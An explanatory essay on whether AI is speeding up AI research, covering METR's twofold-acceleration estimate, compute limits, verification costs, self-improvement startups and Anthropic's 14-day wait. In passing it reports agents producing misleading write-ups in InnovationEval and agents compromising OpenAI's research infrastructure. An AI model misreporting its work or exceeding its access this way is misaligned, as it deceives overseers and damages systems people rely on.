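Self-reports deserve particular caution. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Controlled trials have problems too. In its February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that recent models speed up software developers, but that some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, and so the trial probably understated the effect. AI companies also have commercial reasons to announce progress. Scientific American quotes computer scientist Mark Riedl, who accuses the big companies of joining a "hype train", and notes that Anthropic's call for a pause came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares.

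### METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal benchmark scores, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the METR staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

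The benchmark part of the estimate uses a score that combines many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for Anthropic's models, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The all-developer figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress looks slower than it was, or because other developers tune their models more to benchmarks.

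METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the largest cause. In informal polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. That is compatible with a twofold acceleration because, by Amdahl's law, if 55% of the work needed for a better model becomes 12 times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes about twice as fast.

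A developer that progresses at twice its old rate for a year makes two years of progress by the old measure. A rival still working at the old rate would need another year to reach the same point. A rival that had sped up 1.5-fold would have made 18 months of progress and would need four more months. This smaller lead is still several times what a 1.1-fold training gain provides. Either lead depends on the difference in speed between the developers, so if both use equally good agents, both progress faster and neither gains a lead.

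Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could accelerate other developers. This suggests that some of Anthropic's advantage comes from practices that rivals could copy, though outsiders can't judge how much.

### Experiment compute

An agent can write ten experiments in an afternoon, but a GPU still has to run them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

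$$\text{rate of software progress}\propto \text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{experiment compute}^{0.45}$$

If agents multiply research labour by four while compute stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. Multiplying labour by ten makes it only 3.5 times as fast. If compute grows in proportion to labour, progress speeds up by the same factor as labour.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them, and that METR's 80% figure includes some of the effect of that compute in AI's share. Counting it separately puts AI's share below half. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If labour and compute grow in step, labour accounts for 55% of the growth, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The argument is partly about how to assign credit, since the company might not have bought the extra compute without the agents. But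 it also means that a rival would need more compute as well as a good rented model to keep up.

The formula also assumes that more labour can always compensate for scarce compute, for example by designing better experiments. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra labour stops helping once all the GPUs are in use. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

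### Checking results and protecting expensive runs

Owen and Bye conclude that the misleading write-ups in InnovationEval reduced the value of using AI for research, because people had to check every result. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours and checking an agent's answer takes two. If the agent always succeeded, the person would work four times as fast. If it succeeds only half the time and the person does the failed tasks by hand, the average is 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 hours, so the speed-up falls to a factor of 1.33.

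Anthropic has found that human code review limits its pace because Claude produces changes faster than people can read them. It now has an automated reviewer check every change, and estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot website.

Mistakes do more damage during a large run. A change that saves 9% of a run's compute isn't worth a 10% chance of ruining the run, although checkpoints reduce how much a failure destroys. Agents can also damage the systems around a run. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. That pause was about two-thirds as long as the lead that a 1.1-fold gain provides.

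### Companies founded to automate AI research

Investors are betting that these obstacles are temporary. The Chinese technology journalist 樊 (2026) reports in *本周AI项目推荐｜Mirendil、INT21、rekursiv.ai ……最热门RSI 公司都在“自我改进”什么* that companies that want AI to improve AI raised more than $1 billion within half a year. Richard Socher, Jeff Clune and six other researchers founded one of them, Recursive, in May, and it is valued at $4.65 billion. Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, started Core Automation in March. Jeff Dean, whose talk on learned kernels and update rules Branwen outlined, founded Discovery Loop in August with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

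The companies' public results are narrower than their ambitions. INT21 published kernels for one kind of attention that run 1.24 to 1.59 times as fast as expert-written ones on one Nvidia chip, but it says these figures don't translate into a speed-up for a whole model. Another company, rekursiv.ai, ran 235 experiments on a set of visual puzzles and raised a model's score from 44.9% to 71.4%. It used a public test set, so some of the gain may come from overfitting. 樊 finds that none of the companies has achieved self-improvement by a strict definition, which requires each generation to inherit a better method for making the next.

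The sums reflect investors' hopes rather than how well the methods work. They are also small compared with the established developers' budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, growing fourfold a year.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on the capabilities of future models. He recommended that the law require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen it.

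The wait costs less than it may seem to, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research *m* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

days of progress at the new speed. With *m* = 1.2, a 14-day wait costs about two days and a 90-day wait costs 15. With *m* = 2, they cost seven and 45. Anthropic has therefore agreed to lose a few days per model, and has not agreed to lose several weeks on its own. This suggests that it considers early research use valuable enough to limit and too valuable to give up for a whole quarter. The choice of 14 days can't give a precise value, because it also reflects what Anthropic thinks it can manage in practice.

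Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled the effect over many generations in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland estimates that keeping the 14-day wait throughout a rapid acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. That estimate generously applies the wait to every small improvement from January 2027, and all the figures are medians of wide ranges.

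Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). In Lifland's model, it sets progress back only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks that is a slight underestimate. If the model is roughly right, access to a better research assistant affects the pace of progress more than the timing of one large training run.

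In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach extremely dangerous capabilities. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

### Agreements to slow down

Making one developer wait helps its rivals unless they have to wait too, in which case their relative positions stay roughly the same. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It doubts that a pause by one company would achieve much beyond changing who leads. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, which makes verification hard, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

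Even inside one company, restricting a model doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of research. When OpenAI imposed stricter security on its Astra model in August, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. Work on weaker models may advance the frontier less, so the restriction could still have slowed progress. But if an agreement limits only one use of a model, developers can move their compute to the next-best use.

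That is an argument for limiting research compute directly, which both Lifland and Tadepalli favour. Tadepalli's case rests on his estimate that compute explains much of the acceleration, so it would weaken if labour turned out to substitute for compute more easily. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also concedes a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading company can influence others more, but being ahead accelerates the field.

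### How far the acceleration might go

Forecasts depend mostly on whether faster research leads to still faster research. Suppose a developer now makes a year's worth of progress, at the old pace, every six months. If its speed doubles after each year's worth, the next two take three months and then six weeks, and an unlimited number would fit within a year. If its speed instead rises from two to three to four times the old pace, and so on, the first five years' worth take about 17 months, and progress stays finite over any finite period.

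The first pattern resembles an extrapolation that *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calls naive, in which compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from METR's findings but allows that bottlenecks could appear. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is weaker than evidence that acceleration will compound, and most of METR's data comes from tasks with clear answers.

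Developers themselves give later dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Owen and Bye wrote in October 2026 that AI was still far from automating AI research, though they described its progress as exceptionally fast.

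Much of the disagreement is about research judgement, the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments. Anthropic tested this by selecting 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asking models for the next step. A separate Claude model, acting as judge and given the outcome of each session, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.
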